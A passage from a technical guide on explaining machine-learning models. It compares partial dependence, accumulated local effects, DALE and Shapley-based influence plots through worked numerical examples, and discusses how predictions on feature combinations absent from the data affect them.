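For a row that starts at x2 = 40, the ALE curve understates the effect of a move to 60 by 7.2. Its total of 10 matches the average row only because the range from 40 to 60 is centred on the mean of x2. The figures in the last line give the contribution of x2 to a row whose x1 falls as x2 rises, at the rate seen in the data. To see what happens when x2 alone changes, one needs the individual curves. ALE has no equivalent of those, because rows can be compared within a bin but the next bin contains different rows.

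Researchers do read ALE curves across intervals. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) summarises each curve by its height at the feature's 90th percentile minus its height at the 10th. In the running example, this difference is 6.4 for x2, the same as for PD, and does not show the bend. The summary is safe if the model is close to additive in that feature, but the ALE curve alone cannot establish that.

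It helps to draw both PD and ALE plots. Molnar reports that in his own applications the two usually looked similar despite correlated features. His rule of thumb is to read the PD plot when they agree, because it is easier to interpret, and the ALE plot when they differ and the features are correlated. The second half of the rule is less reliable, since in the running example the curves differ and PD has the right shape for each row. It is better to treat a disagreement as a sign of an interaction or of odd predictions away from the data, and the individual curves may help to tell which.

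### Features without an order

ALE adds up changes between neighbouring values, so the values need an order. Categories such as cities or car makers have no natural order, so Apley and Zhu derive one from the other features. For each pair of categories, they measure how much the distribution of each remaining feature differs, and add up these differences. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the categories along a line, with similar ones close together. Two seasons with similar temperatures and weather, for instance, end up near each other. Changing a row from one category to the next is then less likely to produce an off-data combination. Where a natural order exists, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* recommends using it.

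For an additive model, the order of the categories doesn't affect the difference in height between any two of them, because the steps in between cancel. With interactions, the order can matter, so an owner who sees a surprising gap between two categories should check whether it remains under a different order. PD doesn't have this problem, since it sets every row to each category separately.

### Using the model's own derivatives

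ALE still alters the data a little, by moving rows to the edges of their bins. Gkolemis and colleagues avoid this with differential accumulated local effects (DALE), which calculates the derivative in ALE's definition at each row's actual values. DALE averages the derivatives within each bin, multiplies each average by the bin's width and adds up the results. For the row with x1 = 13 in the table of ten rows, the derivative is 0.8 and the bin is 6 wide, which gives 4.8, the same as ALE. The two methods agree for this row because its individual curve is straight.

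For neural networks, standard software calculates the derivatives for all features in one pass. On the bike data, with 11 features, DALE took 1.4 seconds and ALE took 10.9 seconds. With 100 features, 100,000 rows and a larger network, DALE took a few seconds and ALE took 15 minutes. Changing the bins afterwards takes almost no computation, because the derivatives stay the same.

DALE is also less sensitive than ALE to widening the bins. Gkolemis and colleagues reduced the number of bins for hour of day from 200 to 25 and measured how far each curve moved, as a fraction of the original curve's variance. The ALE curve moved by 0.79 and the DALE curve by 0.03. They attribute ALE's larger change to moving rows to distant bin edges, which can create feature combinations absent from the training data.

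DALE is useless for ordinary tree models, whose predictions change in steps and have a derivative of zero everywhere else. Even with a neural network, it could miss a sudden change between observed values, because the derivative may be small at all of them. An ordinary ALE difference across the same bin would include the whole change. The proof that DALE is unbiased rules out this case by assuming that the prediction is linear in the feature within each bin. Ordinary ALE is therefore safer for an owner looking for jumps, such as the one between ages 86 and 87 in the pneumonia model.

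### Measuring importance with ALE

The owner of a model with hundreds of features can't study every plot and needs a way to choose which ones to look at. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) proposes ranking features by the variance of their ALE curves over the data. The paper reports the square root of this variance, which is in the units of the prediction. In the running example, the square root is 12.0 for x1 and 2.6 for x2.

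This score is low for a feature whose effects cancel in the average, so they add a measure of total importance. They link one difference from each bin into a path, preferably joining rows with similar values for their other features, instead of averaging the differences within each bin. This produces many curves, and total importance is the variance across all of them. They prove that it is never smaller than the variance of the ALE curve, and that the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions. The owner can therefore use a large gap to identify which single-feature plots not to trust.

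In their model of bike rentals, working day ranked fifth of ten features by its ALE curve, with a score of 0.09, but second by total importance, with 0.56. The model predicts rush-hour peaks on working days and none on other days, and averaging over the hours cancels most of that difference.

Zhu and Apley also tested the measure on 10,000 simulated rows in which x1 and x2 were equally important and x3 was less so. A neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. Total importance ranked x3 last for all three models. Importance based on the usual Shapley values ranked x3 first for the random forest, and Zhu and Apley attribute this to poor predictions away from the data. Their measure took 2 to 3 seconds per feature, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values from a general-purpose package.

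The variances of the ALE curves do not add up to the model's total variance. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) expresses them as shares but warns that these are only relative measures when features depend on each other. In the running example, the ALE curve for x1 has a variance of 144, while the predictions have a variance of only 98, because a high x1 usually comes with a low x2 that offsets part of its effect. The share of x1 alone would therefore be 147%.

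Like other importance scores, these have no sign, so they could not have exposed the inverted effect of stage in the bladder-cancer model.

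## The case for per-point influence plots

Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce a dataset to one curve per feature. A per-point influence plot shows a dot for every row. The horizontal axis gives the feature's value, and the vertical axis gives its contribution to the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction. If the model predicts 243.5 for a row and 232.6 on average, the heights of that row's dots across all the features' plots add up to 10.9.

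### The Shapley value of a feature

When features interact, there is no obvious way to divide the 10.9 among them, because what one feature adds depends on which others are already known. Shapley's rule reveals the row's feature values one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes when a given feature is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. For a row x with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

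φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the features revealed before i are exactly those in S. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

Most models can't make a prediction with some features missing, so the missing values are taken from other rows, called the background sample, which are often drawn from the training data. To calculate v(S), the software copies the values of the features in S from the row being explained into each background row, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. This is the PD calculation for all the features in S at once, which is why *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*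 (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) defines v as the PD function.

With two features, the formula has two terms of equal weight:

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

The table applies it to a row of the running example with x1 = 12 and x2 = 45. The background sample is the three rows from the earlier PD example: (6, 59), (10, 50) and (14, 41).

| Known about the row | Predictions for the background rows | Average |
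|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.9, 235.0, 250.9 | 232.6 |
| x2 = 45 | 210.5, 232.5, 254.5 | 232.5 |
| x1 = 12 | 253.3, 247.0, 240.7 | 247.0 |
| Both | 243.5, 243.5, 243.5 | 243.5 |

Revealing x2 first lowers the expected prediction by 0.1, from 232.6 to 232.5. Revealing x2 after x1 lowers it by 3.5, from 247.0 to 243.5. The Shapley value of x2 is the average of these two changes, −1.8. For x1 the changes are 14.4 and 11.0, so its Shapley value is 12.7. The two Shapley values add up to 10.9.

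Three background rows are too few for real use. With the whole population as background, the value for x2 is −2.55. The third line of the table also uses the pair x1 = 12 and x2 = 59, which practically never occurs, so these plots rely on off-data combinations just as PD does. (Conditional Shapley values, which fill in the missing features only from rows that resemble the one being explained, largely avoid such combinations but are harder to estimate.)

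The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature. With 20 features there are more than a million values of v to calculate for each row, so software usually samples the orders or uses the model's structure. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for trees that takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. Tree SHAP weights the branches of a tree in the same way as Friedman's shortcut for PD, so it too is only approximate when features are correlated.

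### Two lines of descent

One line of work began with discrimination by automated decision systems. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) imagine a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, so a correlation between gender and hiring can't show which of them the software uses. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value and finds that the share of women approved stays at 20%. Replacing lifting ability in the same way does change that share, so the software must be using lifting ability and ignoring gender.

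Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is the change in an outcome of interest under this kind of random replacement. Datta and colleagues tested it by training classifiers with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression that predicted arrests, removing gender lowered the correlation between gender and the model's decisions only from 0.265 to 0.253, but it lowered the QII of gender from 0.135 to zero. Influences of this kind can therefore show a model's owner clearly whether the model ignores a feature. On an influence plot, an unused feature appears as a flat row of dots at zero.

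Replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter together. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either input alone makes no difference. Datta and colleagues evaluated 19,537 people in a dataset on incomes, and for more than half of them, no input had any influence on its own. They therefore randomised sets of inputs and used Shapley's rule to divide the resulting influence among the individual inputs. They justify the rule as the only one that satisfies three conditions: the influences add up to the total, two inputs with the same effect get the same influence, and an input whose contribution is larger in every set gets a larger influence.

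Their paper shows each person's results in a bar chart. A man they call Mr. Z had no history of drug use or smoking, but a model trained to predict arrests flagged him anyway, and his chart showed that race, age and gender had influenced the result most. TruEra's influence sensitivity plot shows one feature's QII values for many people.

The other line of work is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they set. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They defined v(S) with conditional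 expectations, then suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which leads to the background sample described above.

QII was one of the six methods. It starts from the complete row and randomises features, whereas SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals them. Averaging over all orders removes this difference, so QII and SHAP plots show the same dots, apart from sampling error, if they use the same model output and background sample.

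Lundberg and colleagues introduced the SHAP dependence plot in 2018 as an alternative to partial dependence plots. Their main example is a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on 9,932 people from an American health survey who were followed for up to 20 years.

### Reading the dots

The overall trend shows whether higher values of the feature go with higher or lower influence, and whether the relation is straight, curved or broken by a jump. A dot above zero means that the feature raised that row's prediction relative to the average. The vertical axis is in the units of the model's output, which are not always the units the owner expects. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) points out that some software calculates the values before the model's final transformation, so a plot for a risk model may be in log odds instead of probabilities.

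Vertical spread shows that a feature's influence differs between rows with the same value of that feature, which happens when the feature interacts with others. In the health survey, systolic blood pressure had quite different influences on the predicted risk of people with the same reading. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. They also calculated the interaction between each pair of features separately. Removing the interactions from the blood-pressure plot left very little spread, and most of the spread they removed came from the interaction with age.

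The owner can look up the row behind any dot that lies far from the others. That row may have an unusual combination of values, a data error or a prediction like the one for Mr. Z. PD and ALE curves don't identify rows to check, because no point on them belongs to a single row.

Colour can also mark a segment of the data. In TruEra's explanation of its plots, Lee highlights people with annual incomes below 100,000 to see whether the model treats a feature differently for them. This is a direct way to look for an effect that is reversed in one subgroup, if the owner thinks of the right subgroup. Lee also overlays a logistic regression and a boosted tree model on one plot, with a dot for each model for every row of data. An owner choosing between two equally accurate models can use such a plot to find the rows where they use a feature differently.

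Shapley values can also track a model over time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies them to a hospital model's error instead of its prediction, and reports that the monitoring plots revealed problems that would otherwise have been invisible. One of the plotted features records whether a procedure took place in a particular room.

### How influence relates to partial dependence

An influence plot and a PD plot of the same model are closely related. Let E be the average prediction. With two features, any model can be written as

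f = E + m₁(x1) + m₂(x2) + I(x1, x2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two PD curves minus E, and I is whatever is left over, the interaction. Then v({2}) − v(∅) is m₂, and v({1, 2}) − v({1}) is m₂ + I. Putting these into the two-feature formula gives

φ₂ = ½ m₂ + ½ (m₂ + I) = m₂ + ½ I

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) gives the rule for any number of features. A row's influence is the centred PD value plus an equal share of every interaction involving the feature: half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

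Equal division has some intuitive appeal. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a small model in which a patient's risk score is 80 with both a fever and a cough and 0 otherwise. They asked how much of the 60-point rise above the average score of 20 to attribute to each symptom. The most common answer was 30 each, which is also the Shapley answer: 20 for each symptom's own effect and 10 for its half of the interaction. But the two symptoms have identical roles in this model, so the example is weak evidence of whether people would divide an interaction equally between features with different roles.

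If the feature has no interactions, there is no joint effect to divide between features, so all rows with the same value get the same influence and the dots trace the PD curve up to a vertical shift. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model of travel data, using the usual approximate algorithm, Kernel SHAP. The dots lay almost exactly on the model's true curve, including its steps. Like PD and ALE, the dots recover the curve's shape however strongly the features are correlated. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* reports that the dots also show a constraint that forces an additive feature's effect to rise, like the one in the repaired bladder-cancer model.

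Interactions make the plot harder to interpret. Bordt and von Luxburg note that an individual Shapley value doesn't show whether it came from the feature's own effect or from complicated interactions. A feature can get a value of zero in a row because several interactions with different signs cancel out, so a single dot at zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature than a whole plot at zero. It is also easy to misread the trend across rows as how the prediction for a single row would change with the feature. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to state with each explanation which conclusions it supports.

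### The running example

The following is a calculation made here, not a published result. It uses the whole population as background. The average prediction is 234.1, slightly below the 235 at the average feature values because the features are negatively correlated. The other terms are the two PD lines and the model itself:

- v({1}) = 175 + 6 x1
- v({2}) = 210 + 0.5 x2
- v({1, 2}) = 200 + x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.1 x1 x2

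Substituting these into the two-feature formula gives the influence of x2:

φ₂ = 0.05 x1 (x2 − 50) + 0.45

The dots form a bent band. To find its middle, average the influence over the rows at each x2, which Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe as a way to turn Shapley values into an effect curve. Rows with a given x2 have an average x1 of 28 − 0.36 x2, so

Mean of φ₂ = 0.05 (28 − 0.36 x2)(x2 − 50) + 0.45 = 2.3 x2 − 0.018 x2² − 69.55

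This is exactly the ALE curve for x2, centred to average zero.

| x2 | PD minus average prediction | Mean influence | Centred ALE | Typical spread of the dots (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4.1 | −6.35 | −6.35 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0.44 |

The equality arises in this example because the interaction is a simple product and the average of x1 changes linearly with x2, but it does not hold in general. For f = x1 x2², with both features standard normal and a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve for x2 is ⅔ρ x2³, while the mean influence is ½ρ (x2³ − x2). If ρ is positive, the ALE curve never falls, but the mean influence falls as x2 increases from about −0.58 to 0.58.

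The last column of the table shows that an interaction does not always spread the dots. The dots for x2 = 50 coincide, although the effect of x2 depends on x1 there just as much as elsewhere. Influence is measured relative to the average, so an average x2 has almost no influence, whatever the value of x1. An owner should therefore check the ends of the plot before concluding that a feature does not interact with others.

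Correlation also narrows the band. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, the spread at x2 = 40 would be 1.0 instead of 0.44, and the middle of the band would be straight. With a correlation of −0.9, rows with the same x2 have similar values of x1, and much of the interaction therefore shows up as a bend in the trend. Someone who saw only this narrow, curved band might wrongly conclude that the model has a curved effect and little interaction.

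The background sample affects the plot too. If x1 averaged 4 in the background rows instead of 10, the coefficient of x2 in each row's influence would change from 0.05 x1 to 0.05 x1 − 0.3, which is negative for rows with x1 below 6. Datta and colleagues say the choice of background depends on the question, since one may want to compare an applicant with the population, a default case or one other person. Two influence plots are comparable only if they use the same background.

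### TruEra's argument against the other plots

Lee argues for influence sensitivity plots over both PD and ALE. The article is a vendor's account of its own product and reports no experiment comparing the three, so its claims can be judged only on their reasoning.

The objection to PD is that it uses unlikely combinations of feature values. Lee's example is a model of car-insurance losses with three features: age, miles driven per month and number of past accidents. PD for accidents pairs 16-year-old new drivers with past accidents. Lee concedes that QII also breaks correlations, but says it accounts for interactions by averaging a feature's influence over every combination of the other features. That averaging does include interactions in the result, but it doesn't remove the 16-year-olds with past accidents. The formula for v(S) may also add more unlikely combinations, because it mixes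 features other than the plotted one.

Lee objects to ALE because the user must choose the width of the intervals. With too many intervals the curve becomes unstable, with too few it loses accuracy, and there is no accepted best practice for choosing. An influence plot shows every point separately, so the user doesn't have to choose a width, and smoothing can't hide a jump. But a user who wants a trend line has to choose a width again, because Asashiba and colleagues say that estimating the average influence at each value from finite data requires some form of scatterplot smoothing.

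Lee's other objection, that ALE curves can't be read across several intervals, also applies to the influence plot in the running example, because the plot's trend is the ALE curve. A reader who follows the middle of the dots from left to right is comparing different rows at each end, just as with ALE.

The stronger argument for influence plots is that they show what a single curve leaves out. Interactions are visible as spread, and the owner can inspect any single row. *Explainable AI for Trees* makes a similar point, that an explanation of one row can stay more faithful to the model than a summary of all of them. These are advantages over a PD or ALE line alone, but they are smaller when PD is plotted with its individual curves, which also show interactions and single rows. The influence plot has one advantage over those curves, because its values add up across features. An owner who finds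 a suspicious row can therefore see, on a common scale, how much each feature contributed to its prediction.

### Crowded plots

Showing every row can make a plot harder to read. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP dependence plots with PD and individual curves on a model of the load on a wind turbine's tower. The model had five inputs, such as wind speed and wave height, and explained 97% of the variance in validation data. The plots led to similar conclusions, but the SHAP plots looked "more disordered", and they found the effect of changing an input easier to see in the smooth curves. They were proposing a new measure based on individual curves, so they had some reason to prefer those curves.

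Palar and colleagues' other example shows that the difficulty lies in the influence values as well as in how the plot looks. In a standard test function with five inputs, x1 interacts only with x2 and has almost no effect on the output when x2 is small, so the individual curves for those rows are nearly flat. Colouring the SHAP plot by x2 revealed the interaction, but they found that the flat region was not immediately clear. This is because the equal-share rule gives x1 only half of the interaction, which isn't enough to cancel x1's average effect over all values of x2 in those rows.

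Colour helps most when one other feature causes the spread. Herbinger and colleagues warn that when several features interact in complex ways, it is hard to find a clear pattern in the coloured dots or in coloured individual curves.

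## Whether to question the model on combinations that never occur

Partial dependence (PD) and the usual Shapley values rely on predictions for feature combinations that don't occur in the data, while accumulated local effects (ALE) needs hardly any. In the running example, 99.7% of rows have an x2 within 6.5 of the value typical for their x1. PD pairs each row's x1 with x2 values from the whole dataset, and about a third of those pairs fall outside that band. With two features, the usual Shapley values depend on the same kind of pairs. Lee concedes that TruEra's influence values also break correlations between features. ALE moves each row's x1 only to the edges of its bin, so nearly all its pairs stay inside the band.

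Critics of partial dependence argue that a model's predictions for pairs of feature values that never occur together are close to arbitrary, so an average that includes them is misleading. Defenders reply that the model still makes these predictions, and an owner looking for faults may want to know about them.

### How models behave away from the data

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Methods that vary one feature independently of the others would evaluate that model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

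They also show how a random forest goes wrong, using 200 simulated rows in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise. Feature x2 had no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with x1 was 0.9. Near the data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, they changed with x2 as well. A tree has no rows in an empty corner, so its prediction there is the average outcome of rows from elsewhere, and the feature it happened to split on determines which rows it uses.

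Linear models without interactions don't have this problem. Hooker and Mentch prove that the partial dependence of such a model on a feature is a straight line whose slope is that feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are.

Feature combinations that never occur in the data can distort explanations of a linear model with interactions much more than those of a random forest. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained three models on Boston house prices. The most accurate on test data was a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which explained about 92% of the variance. For one house it predicted a price of 6.0, compared with an average of 22.5, yet the Shapley value of the tax rate was 448. The calculation included a prediction of about −1000 for an altered version of the house. Since Shapley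 values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, those of the other features had to total about −465. Off-data combinations had little overall effect on the results for the neural network and the random forest.

A forest can't produce such extremes because its predictions stay within the range of the values in its leaves. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that neural networks have no such limit. A forest's predictions away from the data can still be badly wrong, but they will look plausible.

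### Apley and Zhu's experiments

Apley and Zhu ran three experiments to see how much this affects the plots. In the first, 200 points lie close to the line x2 = x1, and the outcome is exactly x1 + x2². They fitted a tree with 100 leaves, roughly the number that cross-validation favoured. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.8, far from any data, the correct prediction is 0.84. The tree's prediction there depends on which rows its splits group with that corner, and outcomes on the line range from about 0.24 where both features are 0.2 to about 1.44 where both are 0.8. The tree's predictions were much too high in that corner, so PD for x1 was too high at low values. They were too low in the opposite corner, so PD for x2 was too low at low values. Both ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola.

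The second experiment adds noise to the outcome and replaces the tree with a small neural network. Apley and Zhu repeated it 50 times, with new data and a new network each time. The cross-validated r² was between 0.965 and 0.975. The noise limits even a perfect model to about 0.972, so the networks were nearly as accurate as possible. All 50 pairs of ALE curves were close to the truth, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be much use.

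These results clearly favour ALE for learning about the formula behind the data. They are less clear about which method is better for finding faults, because Apley and Zhu compare the curves with that formula and not with the fitted networks. PD correctly averages each network's predictions over the combinations it uses. The PD curves varied because the networks, though about equally accurate, behaved differently away from the line. Someone about to deploy one of these networks might well want to know that, and neither the accuracy nor the ALE curves would have revealed it.

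The third experiment uses real data on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington and a neural network with a cross-validated r² of about 0.90. One of its features is the "feeling temperature", which accounts for humidity and wind and is strongly correlated with the measured temperature. The ALE curve rises until about 26 °C and then falls, while the PD curve is still rising beyond 40 °C. Apley and Zhu trust the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, since few people want to cycle in such heat.

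There is no known true curve to compare them with, and both curves can describe the network correctly. In hours that were hot, a slightly higher feeling temperature lowers the predicted rentals. Setting the feeling temperature to 40 °C in every row, including winter nights, raises the average prediction. A faulty sensor or a mistake in one column of the data can produce an hour that feels like 40 °C while the thermometer reads 5 °C, even though the weather can't. Combinations that never occur may not explain the whole gap between the curves, because PD and ALE can differ through interactions alone, as they do in the running example.

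### Two forests with the same accuracy

Grömping's simulation allows a stricter check because her data come from the formula of the running example, which gives the right prediction for every combination. Her two forests have 1,000 trees each. In one, every split must use a feature picked at random, and in the other, each split can use whichever of the two features works better. The table compares the forests with two linear models on the training data and on the grid that includes the empty corners.

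| Model | Variance explained in the training data | Mean squared error on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the interaction | 96.2% | 0.044 |
| Linear, without the interaction | 94.4% | 29 |
| Forest, feature picked at random | 95.3% | 336 |
| Forest, better of the two features | 95.3% | 133 |

The two forests fit the training data about equally well, but one has two and a half times the grid error of the other. The linear model without the interaction fits the training data slightly worse than both forests but has far lower grid error. With uncorrelated features, the forests' grid errors fall to 84 and 32, so correlation accounts for most of the problem.

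Grömping then looked at why PD and ALE differ for the worse forest. Each row's curve for x2 rises slightly near the row's actual value and falls at values farther from it. Only a minority of rows have actual values near any given x2, so the falling stretches offset the rising ones in the average, and the PD curve is almost flat. ALE adds up only the changes near rows' actual values. The ALE curve has roughly the true slope in the middle of the range but dips towards the ends, where there are few rows.

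This result counts against using PD to find faults. The bad off-data predictions cancelled out a real effect, and the flat curve wrongly suggests that x2 hardly matters. The curve has no strange shape that might have made an owner suspicious. If the effect near the data had been in the wrong direction, PD could have hidden that in the same way.

### False alarms and real warnings

Molnar and colleagues say that using combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data can be a mistake when studying how a model behaves on realistic data, but the right choice when studying its sensitivity outside the data. For a model's owner, the choice then depends on whether such combinations could arise once the model is in use.

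Some combinations, such as pregnant men, will never occur. If an odd stretch of a PD curve comes entirely from them, it is a false alarm. Others are possible but missing from the training data, and Grömping considers these the more important problem. Her second example is a dataset of 392 cars, in which engine size and horsepower are strongly correlated. The cars date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when powerful engines were nearly always large. A modern turbocharged car can have a small engine and a lot of power, so a fuel-economy model trained on the old cars would now have to make predictions for a combination that was almost absent from its training data.

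Grömping fitted a linear model with interactions and a random forest to these cars, and each explained about 88% of the variance. For horsepower, the linear model's PD curve differs from its ALE curve and from both of the forest's curves. She thinks this is probably because the interaction terms contribute a lot at extreme combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine, where the forest's individual curves are flat. Someone who expected to use the model on such cars would have good reason to investigate this difference, which the ALE curves alone would not have shown.

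Combinations absent from the data can also arise without any change in the population. A column may switch from miles to kilometres, or an applicant may alter only the form entry that improves her score. ALE gives no warning about these cases because it leaves out the model's predictions for them. An ALE curve that agrees with common sense is therefore evidence only about rows like those in the data.

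PD isn't a very good test for off-data faults either. It averages predictions for realistic and unrealistic rows together, so a bend in the curve doesn't show which combinations caused it. An owner worried about small, powerful cars can enter a few into the model and read the predictions, or look at the far ends of the individual curves. Grömping advises using flexible models with great care, or not at all, for cases that are exceptional relative to the training data.

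### The same choice for Shapley values

The usual Shapley values are interventional, meaning they fill in a row's unknown features from any background row. Conditional Shapley values use only similar rows, as the marginal plot does. Both can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, which is the marginal plot's main defect.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, demonstrate this with the model f = x1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. With no features revealed, the expected prediction is ½. Revealing x2 first changes it to x1, because x2 gives away the value of x1. Revealing x2 after x1 changes nothing. The conditional Shapley value of x2 is the average of the two changes:

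φ₂ = ½ (x1 − ½) + ½ × 0 = x1/2 − ¼

This is 0.25 or −0.25, half the difference between the prediction and its average, even though the model doesn't use the feature. The interventional value is zero.

Conditional values can give credit to an ignored feature even when the features are not exact copies. If the formula in the running example were 6 x1, the model would ignore x2, but the conditional value of x2 would be −1.08 (x2 − 50), and its influence plot would show a clear downward slope. With the full formula, raising x2 increases the prediction in more than 99% of rows, but the middle of the band of dots for conditional values slopes down by about 0.78 per unit at x2 = 50. With interventional values, it slopes up by 0.5.

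Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional values because it is correlated with the inputs.

Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should use Lundberg and Lee's interventional approximation rather than their conditional definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so an attribution should measure how the output changes when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone. They also ran tests on linear models, defining the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The interventional values were closer to the correct attributions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems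 because, for a linear model, that definition is exactly the interventional value.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this circularity. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. Conditional values were better for learning about the world. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional values identified more of the 40.

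*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises an argument that Aas, Jullum and Løland made against interventional values in risk management. These values evaluate the model at points that the data never reach, and can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. The 448 for the Boston tax rate fits that description. Conditional values can also help detect discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that credit for an unused feature can reveal a proxy, as when a lender's model ignores race but uses neighbourhood instead. However, conditional values require a model of how the features are related, which can introduce errors of its own.

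Interventional values are the better default for finding faults in a particular model. With conditional values, an owner can't tell whether the model uses a feature or only something correlated with it. An owner who suspects a proxy can check the correlations directly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Some methods try to get the benefits of both approaches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to the region where the data lie. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two kinds of value in one explanation, so that a reader can separate the model's behaviour from the contribution of the correlations.

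### Keeping the plots closer to the data

Cutting each individual curve to the range that the data support before averaging is a possible repair for PD, but Grömping warns that it turns PD back towards the marginal plot. In the running example, the average at x2 = 40 would come mostly from rows with a high x1 and the average at x2 = 60 mostly from rows with a low x1, so the plot would again reflect the effect of x1.

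Her alternative, stratified PD, draws a separate PD curve for each group of rows. She tried it on the worse of her two forests, splitting the rows into four equal groups by x1. The overall PD curve had been almost flat, but the curves for the upper three groups rose, as they should. The curve for the lowest group fell slightly, although the true slope there averages about +0.25.

Stratifying reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In the running example, the correlation is −0.9 over all rows, but about −0.37 within each of the middle two groups and about −0.71 within each of the outer two, which cover a wider range of x1. The curves for the outer groups therefore depend more on combinations absent from the data than the curves for the middle groups do.

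Grömping split the 392 cars into five groups by horsepower and drew PD for engine size in each group. Predicted fuel economy fell as engine size increased, steeply for the least powerful cars and hardly at all for the most powerful. Grouping by horsepower also made the cars within each group more alike in weight and number of cylinders, because all these features are correlated.

*ggRandomForests* (2015), a guide to a software package, already used this kind of plot to show PD for house values in six groups by number of rooms. Molnar and colleagues describe a related method that interprets the model separately within subgroups to keep the results true to both the model and the data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests stratified PD as a check for interactions, but advises against any use of PD with highly correlated features because it "assumes feature independence".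 This advice is too strict, because PD recovers the effects in an additive model whatever the correlation. The difficulty arises when the model's predictions are poor for combinations outside the data.

Grouping similar rows becomes harder when a feature is correlated with many others. Zhu and Apley describe this problem for importance scores that shuffle a feature within such groups. With many features, the groups have to be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within wide groups again creates combinations outside the data. Stratified PD has the same limitation.

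It also helps to mark where the data are thin. Hooker and Mentch draw each individual curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible given the row's other features, so a reader can see which stretches are extrapolation. The choice of grid matters too, even for independent features. If a feature has a few extreme values, an equally spaced grid puts many points in the gap between them and the rest of the data. Molnar and colleagues recommend quantiles or randomly chosen observed values instead.

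A model's owner can test separately how it behaves away from the data. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled one feature of the Boston data, both freely and with a restriction that kept rows close to the data, and compared the distributions of the predictions. For the regression with interactions, the free shuffle produced a long tail of extreme predictions, most of which disappeared under the restricted shuffle. This check works for models whose predictions can become extreme. It could easily miss the problem in Grömping's forests, whose predictions never leave the range of the training outcomes, even though their typical errors on the grid are about 12 and 18.

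## What averages hide

An average can mislead even when every combination of feature values behind it is realistic. If a feature raises the prediction for most rows and lowers it for a few, the average shows only a rise. The organ-transplant score mentioned earlier has this kind of fault, and it is far more common in some age groups than in others. The type of plot and the size of the group determine whether an owner can see such a fault.

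### Two groups with opposite effects

A small model shows the problem (the calculation is made here and is not a published result):

f = s × x

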